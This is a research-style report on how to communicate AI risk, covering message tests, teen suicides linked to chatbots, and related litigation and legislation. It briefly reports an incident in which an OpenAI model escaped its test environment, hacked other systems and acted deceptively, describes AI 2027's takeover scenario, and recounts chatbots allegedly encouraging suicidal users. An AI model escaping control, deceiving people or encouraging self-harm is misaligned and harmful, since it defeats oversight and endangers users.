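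Two of the three barriers do little to explain why messages about extinction would be less effective than messages about other subjects. A teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death, yet it is the researchers' main example of a story that engaged the public. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving should also underestimate the threat to jobs. The lack of a personal connection is a better explanation, and research on climate change gives it some support. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 ways of encouraging 7,624 participants to act. Those that stressed the social relevance of climate change did most to get people to share news articles about it. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge they have no experiments showing that any of the three barriers affects how people respond to warnings about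 AI.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length but used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus, and telling a story. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online survey panels each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

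This method is called maximum difference scaling. Its main advantage is that people can't give every message top marks, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people see the same four messages and make these choices:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
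|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take your job | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| AI is unsafe for children | 25 | 15 | +0.10 |
| AI makes a bad therapist | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| AI could end humanity | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

Each person adds one point to one message and takes one away from another, so the scores always sum to zero. One message has to come last, however persuasive they all are. The scores also don't show disagreement. In the example, half the people had a strong view about the therapist message, but it scores the same as a message that nobody chose as best or worst.

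In the real test, each person saw 60 messages (15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. With that many appearances, chance differences in who answered would typically move a message's score by only one or two hundredths of a point, too little to cast serious doubt on the results.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

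The result for weapons complicates the researchers' conclusion, because an attack with such weapons would also be a catastrophe that few Americans have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security raised the weapons score. If so, people will respond to a warning about mass death when they already believe in the danger.

People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Women favoured messages about children more than men did. People without children still ranked that theme second. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

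The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results some groups ranked it second from last, and people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a new organisation to improve communication about AI safety, repeats the overstated claim that the theme did worst in every demographic group.

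Focus groups also revealed a problem with the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect their position. The most compelling of the 18 messages can therefore still lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative. Children may be the better subject for a campaign, since parents cannot protect a child from a badly designed product by retraining. Participants also repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died after using chatbots.

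### What people worry about and search for

The message test followed a larger survey, in which the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces making their lives less secure, rather than as a separate problem. If they are right, the low ranking understates how much AI matters to people, since some of those who named unemployment may have been thinking partly of AI.

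The survey is less clear about loss of control. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that concern held steady at around 60%. The two figures probably come from different questions, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

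The researchers also used the survey to look for people who might join a campaign. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and a computer program sorted them into 20 groups by their answers. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents five of these groups as the closest to taking civic action. One, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", represents about 20 million people who use AI eagerly but are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. Another, the "World Guardians", represents about 31 million mostly affluent and socially progressive people who sign petitions and vote. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war. A campaign only about jobs would suit the first group much better than the second.

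Trippenbach and colleagues also examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but even the peak was very low, and the Bletchley summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose along with searches for "AI suicide" when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager.

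The news probably caused the rise, given the timing, but the data stop a few weeks later, too soon to show whether people stayed interested. Searches are also a crude measure of concern. Someone frightened by the Center for AI Safety's statement might have looked up Geoffrey Hinton or "will AI kill us", and neither search would appear in these figures. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and suggest that donations and membership of campaign groups would be better measures.

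### What a ranking leaves out

The test shows which messages people prefer, but not how well any of them work, because the researchers did not ask for people's opinions before and after reading a message or record whether anyone signed anything. A message about extinction could lose to one about jobs by persuading 28% of people to sign a petition instead of 30%, or 1% instead of 3%. The test can't distinguish these cases, though a campaign about extinction would be hopeless only in the second. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by contrast, surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles, one version of which was about severe risks to society.

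Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real", scored so badly that it dragged down the whole theme. Without it, the other two averaged zero. The same could be true of existential risk if one or two of its messages were clumsy. Suppose that the scores of messages on a single theme typically vary by 0.15 (their standard deviation). The average of three then has a standard error of

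0.15 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.09,

several times the error that comes from sampling people. Surveying ten times as many people would not reduce it, but writing more messages would.

None of the six themes was about the environment, so the test could not have shown whether messages about electricity bills or water supplies would move people more than messages about jobs. The test also took place 11 months before the September 2026 warnings from AI insiders filled the news. Extinction may still come last, but a survey taken when most people had no recent event to connect with it is not enough to show that.

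### Tests that measured something else

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their participation in campaigns. It proposed to test messages by whether people would sign a petition or join a group. The resulting randomised trial tested 11 arguments about harms from AI on 3,467 British adults. More than a quarter then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

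According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. In its own account, in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, Social Change Lab also ranks the environment first and extinction last, and reports that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety.

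The American and British tests used different methods and both put extinction last, so that result is fairly credible. The evidence for the jobs argument is much weaker, since it came first in one test and well behind the environment in the other. The order of the British arguments is also less certain than the scores suggest. Dividing 3,467 people equally among 11 arguments gives about 315 for each. If around a quarter of people sign, two groups of that size have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for campaigns against data centres, recently funded Social Change Lab and had a reason to welcome the result. But the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they had less room to choose a convenient analysis.

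A separate experiment also suggests that environmental arguments work. Brodeur and two colleagues found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

Campaigns against data centres have drawn far more people than protests about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts about 300 people at a London march organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, with more than 1,800 signatures on one Pennsylvania town's petition against a data centre. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and Care2's petition about extinction had over 29,000 signatures. Campaigns against data centres also have an advantage unrelated to the environment.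 As ZNetwork points out, each data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, so residents know which officials to lobby and can win. People who worry about superintelligence have no local official who can block it.

Messages about catastrophe appear more effective when researchers ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more in favour of federal regulation. But, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, participants could guess which answer the researcher wanted, and the result does not show whether an article on jobs would have done better.

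The existential risk headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested also shifted opinion a little. This is compatible with extinction ranking last, because a message can persuade people and still appeal to them less than the alternatives.

### A real incident changes the reception

The most useful evidence for advocates who want to talk about catastrophe comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In focus groups that summer, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script told them to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

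For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious recommends starting with current concerns such as jobs and children, then describing the incident, warning of future catastrophes, and finally proposing specific rules. This differs from the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* because it keeps catastrophe in the message but no longer puts it first. The results suggest that the problem with extinction messages is partly a lack of examples, as the availability heuristic would predict.

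However, focus groups are small, and Engagious changed more than one thing between the two rounds. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Other news about AI could also have affected participants, even those who had missed this incident. Randomly assigning participants to versions with and without the story would show how much of the difference came from the story.

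Group discussions can still reveal things that surveys miss, because people usually talk to others about a message before acting on it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used six discussions, with a total of 36 people, to retest messages that had done well in a survey experiment.

### From jobs to rules on catastrophic risk

Even a successful campaign about jobs might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A worker who fears being replaced may want retraining, better unemployment benefits or limits on automation, none of which would make a dangerous model safer.

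Trippenbach and colleagues answer that salience creates "policy demand". When many groups of voters want something done about AI, each for its own reasons, legislators have a motive to act, and the laws they pass can cover more than the original complaints. Environmental policy grew this way out of separate concerns about clean air, wildlife and energy supplies. Similarly, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. The researchers admit that none of this would happen automatically. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, or companies might persuade them that the issue is a moral panic. Advocates would have to keep linking each harm to the case for broader rules.

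Supporters of this strategy can point to California's broad privacy law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how outrage over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, helped bring about the law, which some twenty other states have since copied. But the scandal and the law were both about privacy, while the strategy for AI requires anger about one kind of harm to produce protection against a very different kind. The essay calls this the least proven of its claims. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but they were separate bills, so they do not show that concern about the first problem helped to solve the second.

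Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that activists campaigning on present-day harms had won bans on facial recognition in cities such as San Francisco, but that these local campaigns had not grown into a wider movement. Participants in the Engagious groups, however, supported all six of the policies they heard about, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Advocates may therefore not need to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to support rules that would help prevent it. Conservatives were warmer towards these specific measures than towards "more regulation" in general, so a campaign about jobs would still have to say which rules it wanted.

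Both kinds of campaign could also make the same demand. Rose (2026), in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, proposed that politicians use that September's alarm about extinction to halt the construction of data centres, which would give governments time to write rules. People who object to a data centre's noise or water use could support the same moratorium as people who fear superintelligence. But the moratorium would slow AI development only if companies couldn't build elsewhere, and residents who had kept a data centre out of their own town would have little reason to oppose building it in another place.

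## Teenage deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were American teenagers who died by suicide after months of conversations with AI chatbots. Their parents sued the companies behind the chatbots. By the end of 2025, both companies had changed their products for minors, and New York and California had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. No campaign about extinction has won such specific results so quickly. But the parents also had experienced allies and demands that companies could meet, so their success is weak evidence for the identifiable-victim effect. The laws and product changes have so far done little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

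### Two families

Sewell, a 14-year-old in Florida, had grown attached to a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. He died in February 2024. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had pushed him towards suicide.

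Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died in April 2025. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group that worked on his parents' lawsuit, describes him as a keen reader who was considering a medical career. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they also accused it of drawing him away from people who could have supported him.

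OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 similar lawsuits early in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 by December.

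On 16 September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother from Texas testified before a Senate subcommittee. Raine told senators that on the day Adam died, Altman had given a talk defending the early release of AI systems "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked who they were low for. The Raines' lawyer had already told Fortune (2025) that the case was about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. AI safety advocates make the same complaint about racing when they warn of extinction.

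The parents' allies had years of experience opposing social media companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which had sued Meta and TikTok for other families, represented Garcia alongside the Tech Justice Law Project. The Center for Humane Technology, founded by critics of social media, advised the Raines' lawyers, according to its *Litigation Case Study*. Its founders had also warned about human extinction in a widely watched 2023 talk on AI. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, pressed for new laws.

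### What changed, and why

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| May 2025 | New York requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children, and the Raines sue OpenAI a day later |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots and children, the parents testify, and OpenAI introduces parental controls |
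| October 2025 | California passes its law, senators propose banning AI companions for minors, and Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families |

California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. The day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

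Garcia's influence on the law is fairly well documented. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months after she sued, she campaigned for it, and when the governor signed it, his office quoted her. Adam's story probably helped the bill pass, but it can't have prompted it, because the bill was already seven months old when his parents sued.

The effect of the stories is harder to separate from the effect of the lawsuits. Newspapers published long accounts of both boys within a day of the filings, and each company promised improvements at almost the same time. Character.AI's later decision to end open-ended chat for minors is more informative. A year of bad publicity had led the company to add filters, warnings and parental tools, but by October 2025, when it announced the decision, its legal danger had grown. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died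 by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in Garcia's case had let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence. The senators had proposed their ban the day before the announcement.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company's description of its steps as "more conservative than our peers". A company being sued has good reason not to say that the lawsuit changed its behaviour, so Character.AI's silence about the lawsuit is weak evidence that it had no effect. The order of events suggests that legal pressure did more than sympathy to bring about the strictest change.

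Officials were also worried about children online before either family sued. Dozens of states had sued Meta in 2023 over its effects on young users. The letter from 44 attorneys general in August 2025 mainly responded to a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children. Without that history, legislators would probably have taken longer to respond to the parents.

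### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the January 2026 settlement also covered families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that its terms are secret. Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether Character.AI was responsible for Sewell's death.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits therefore probably hastened a failure that would have happened anyway.

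States intervened almost at once. On 14 October, Oregon and other states filed a notice asking the bankruptcy court to protect children and other users (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to sell users' chats along with the platform. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The package also included Character.AI's own risk scores for users, and the states found nothing in the deal to limit what the buyer could do with it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data,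 AGs say*).

Eight days after that objection, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer, which had bid over $32 million, and said the sale would exclude the accounts and data of under-18s. The announcement does not credit the attorneys general, but given the timing, they probably had some influence. Adults' chats would still pass to the new owner if the court approves the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

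### Did it matter that people knew their names?

The two cases look like examples of the identifiable-victim effect, but they differ from what the laboratory experiments tested. The stories of two boys with names, photographs and grieving parents achieved more than warnings about billions of deaths, and searches for "AI regulation" rose when newspapers reported Adam's story. The experiments, which mostly failed in larger retests, tested whether people give more to help one identified victim. Sewell and Adam were already dead, and the campaign asked legislators to protect other, unidentified children.

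The lawsuits over ChatGPT allow a rough comparison between minors and adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Two of the dead were minors, Adam and a 17-year-old, and the others were 23, 26 and 48. The adults were also named and their families also told their stories, but this was evidently not enough to get adults the same protection. The senators' ban and the strictest company changes apply only to minors.

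Anonymity also did not prevent officials from acting. The mother from Texas testified without giving her name, and the attorneys general defended the chats of 2.1 million children they could not name. In 2023, by contrast, a Belgian newspaper used a pseudonym when it reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot, and no comparable legislation followed. His anonymity may have been one reason, but he was also an adult, and his widow did not bring a lawsuit that could force the company to respond.

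*From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains the public's reaction without relying on identifiability. A reported death comes easily to mind, and any parent can imagine losing a child. This may explain the attention, but the legal changes also depended on what the parents could do with it. They could blame a particular company for particular design choices. The remedies they asked for, such as parental controls and age limits, already existed elsewhere and would not require anyone to stop developing AI. A company that refused risked paying damages. The parents' organisations could keep raising the subject with legislators after newspapers had stopped covering it.

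People who fear extinction have few of these advantages. Nobody can sue for a death that has not happened, and there is no agreed fix that a company could install within a month. To measure the effect of naming plaintiffs, researchers could compare lawsuits by named plaintiffs with similar ones by anonymous plaintiffs, and count the news reports, hearings and company changes that followed each. With only a few dozen cases, though, they could detect only a large difference.

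### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium threatened rules on both companion chatbots and catastrophic risks, so campaigners for either had a reason to oppose it. Child-safety groups, AI safety groups, unions and musicians fought it, as did 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, worked on both issues. It campaigned against the moratorium and co-sponsored California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks.

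The moratorium's supporters tried to win over its critics with a compromise. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws, provided these placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents said this condition could make the exemption worthless, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She said Congress should not block state laws before passing its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill aimed mainly at social media. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

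The coalition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Blackburn's explanation is better evidence, because the compromise collapsed when she left it. She gave child safety as a main reason, along with protecting musicians and conservatives, and did not cite extinction. AI safety groups therefore got the result they wanted largely because of other people's arguments.

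That coalition is easy to split. In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and his advisers to draft a bill overriding them. The order exempted child-safety laws from the proposed bill but made no exception for laws on catastrophic risks. If Congress passed a bill on those terms, child-safety groups would keep the laws they had won and have less reason to defend the others.

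### Children and rogue AI in the same lawsuits

The two subjects came together more closely on 14 October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, and that many of the charges repeat ones Meta had settled in August. But the states also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, previously a grievance mainly among AI safety researchers.

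Without the Hugging Face incident, the states would have had much less to say about rogue agents. Child-safety campaigning had given them both legal arguments against technology companies and lawyers who knew how to use them. A victory might still do little about catastrophic risk, because a company that has misled consumers can comply with the law by making more modest claims about its products while continuing to build the same systems.

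### Would rules for children help prevent a catastrophe?

Supporters of a joint approach argue that child-safety cases build the capacity to regulate AI in general. Attorneys general who sue over chatbots have to learn how the technology works, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. If courts treat chatbots as products, developers could become liable for releasing any model without enough testing. Two weeks after the parents testified, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to establish such liability for AI systems generally. The 2023 pause letter had also called for liability.

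The argument against this approach is that most of the rules won so far do not address extinction. Age checks and break reminders apply to products in public use, but a dangerous model could cause harm before its developer releases it. The model in the Hugging Face incident escaped from a test environment, where no law on companion chatbots would have applied. Companies can also accept rules for children with little change to their main plans. In January 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in backing a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of AI while continuing to develop more powerful models.

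Some politicians work on both problems, though not necessarily because one led them to the other. Hawley chaired the parents' hearing and that same month introduced a bill with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of human control. But the two had already proposed licensing powerful models in 2023, before either boy died. Blackburn is a more promising example for supporters of the joint approach. She had long campaigned for children's safety online, and in December 2025 she proposed a federal AI law that would both protect children and require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks.

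## Saying outright that AI could kill everyone

Some advocates argue that if AI is likely to kill everyone, campaigners should say so from the start instead of leading with harm to jobs or children, because nobody will support measures strong enough to prevent it without knowing what the measures are for. Their warnings include a bestselling book and a widely read scenario. People who hear such a warning in full tend to become more worried, but few of them marched or volunteered until events in the summer and autumn of 2026 made the claim easier to believe.

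### MIRI gives up on diplomacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research into controlling superintelligence. In 2023 it began addressing the general public, with a TED talk and the *Time* article that did best in one of the Existential Risk Observatory's tests. The next year it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

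MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, it reports that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already consider reasonable, and avoid risking its credibility by sounding weird. It rejected the advice, partly because plenty of other groups were already following it. MIRI wrote that many people in those groups agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down version in public. It also thought that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions.

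It mainly argues that because legislators trade concessions, a bill meant to prevent extinction will end up as a weak compromise unless the people voting on it understand its purpose. This directly challenges the hope that anger about present-day harms will lead to rules against catastrophe.

MIRI accepted that some people would discount its views or stop inviting it to meetings. It left other groups to organize protests and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities, believing that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones, it would be too late. Yet in the Engagious focus groups, the story of a real AI escaping its test environment persuaded conservatives who had been unmoved by warnings alone. Less serious incidents may do more for MIRI's case than it expected.

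### If anyone builds it

The strategy called for a short, powerful book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue goals other than human welfare, and would kill people as a side effect. They propose an international treaty that would prohibit anyone from owning more than a handful of advanced AI chips without monitoring.

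The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. On its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) listed admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress that January. None of this shows how many people read the book or changed their minds. A few thousand sales in a week can put a book on a bestseller list, and the United States has about 270 million adults.

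Reviewers were divided. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron found the book readable but its argument fatally flawed. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called the title hyperbolic and had not planned to read the book, despite reading about AI all year. He still reviewed it 14 months after it came out, which suggests that an extreme title can put people off and yet keep a book under discussion.

### AI 2027

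Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with three other forecasters and the blogger Scott Alexander. It makes the danger vivid by telling a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. In one ending, they kill nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the other, the leading company slows down in time.

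The forecasters were blunt for a different reason from MIRI. They wanted predictions concrete enough for others to criticise, and found that writing out the whole story raised questions they would otherwise have missed. A full story also gives readers something to picture, which research on availability suggests should make the danger feel more likely. Nobody seems to have tested this on the scenario's readers, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that the public found the scenario unrealistic.

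A video about "AI 2027" by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, drew millions of views. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that he had read the paper. When the interviewer asked whether the government might need to pause AI, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The administration kept promoting rapid development, which shows that a warning can reach a senior official without changing policy much.

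Putting 2027 in the title heightens advocates' old worry about false alarms. Several of the forecasters thought later dates were more likely, but people remember the year on the cover.

### Do people reject reminders of death?

According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death first push the thought away, for instance by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend the values and groups that will outlive them. If the theory is right, warning people that AI could kill everyone would make some of them dismiss the danger. It might make others more patriotic, and so more eager for their country to win the AI race.

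In the usual experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the rest write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as toothache. Everyone then rates an essay that praises their country and another that criticises it. A 2010 meta-analysis found that thinking about death had an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology.

Larger experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 students in Norway and 784 Americans online, using an analysis registered in advance. Writing about death made neither group more patriotic. The Many Labs 4 project had 21 laboratories repeat one of the theory's best-known experiments with more than 2,000 people. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence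 interval from −0.03 to 0.17. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects* classes this as a failed replication. Other statisticians reanalysed the data in many ways, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* reports that most of the analyses counted against the effect.

The theory still has some support. One psychologist who has argued against it for three decades says his own laboratory has found the effect more than a dozen times. In *Registered Replication Report*, a study of 3,447 people in 11 countries, Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed the more basic claim that a reminder of death brings further thoughts of death to mind. But those thoughts were strongest straight after the reminder, when, according to the theory, people should be suppressing them. This research gives advocates little reason to avoid mentioning death.

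### Fear and something to do about it

Research on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it, is more encouraging. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. People who received the more frightening message moved towards its recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a random person from the frightened group scores higher than a random person from the comparison group is

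Φ(0.29 ÷ √2) ≈ 58%,

where 50% would mean no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. Eighty-nine of the samples involved messages that mentioned death, and terror management theory's predictions about them failed.

Messages worked better when they included a statement that people could carry out the recommended action or that the action would work. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect was 0.31 to 0.55 with such a statement and 0.13 to 0.29 without one. Messages were also more effective when they recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change in habits. By analogy, a frightening article about AI should produce signatures more easily than regular volunteers.

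Efficacy mattered more in a stricter analysis. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In these, a more threatening message changed what people did only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear works even without an efficacy statement comes from a measure that combines behaviour with attitudes and intentions. Campaigners who want people to act should probably give more weight to the six experiments, though six is a small number.

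"Everyone dies" is about as severe as a threat can be, but that severity may not help much. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (difference −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24), though a modest advantage for either remains possible.

Efficacy is a bigger problem for AI campaigners. Most of this research concerns health, where a frightened smoker can reduce her own risk by quitting. Someone frightened of superintelligence has no equivalent step, and participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys rated ordinary citizens' ability to reduce the risk of extinction as low. Blunt campaigners do try to offer hope. The book's title begins with "if", and Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments can still prevent anyone from building superintelligence. This makes a treaty sound effective, but it doesn't tell readers how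 much difference they would make by writing a letter or joining a march.

The effect of a gloomy message can depend on the action people are asked to take, as an experiment on climate change shows. *Addressing climate change with behavioral interventions* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy text about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious task, picking out numbers on a screen, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees planted, and the gloomy text reduced it.

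The drop does not prove that gloomy messages discourage effort, because participants may have had less patience for the task after working through an intervention. But an advocacy group that judged the text by how often people shared it would have chosen a message that did not increase effort on a harder task.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at a public event at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in discussion with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people as they arrived and again at the end, asking them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

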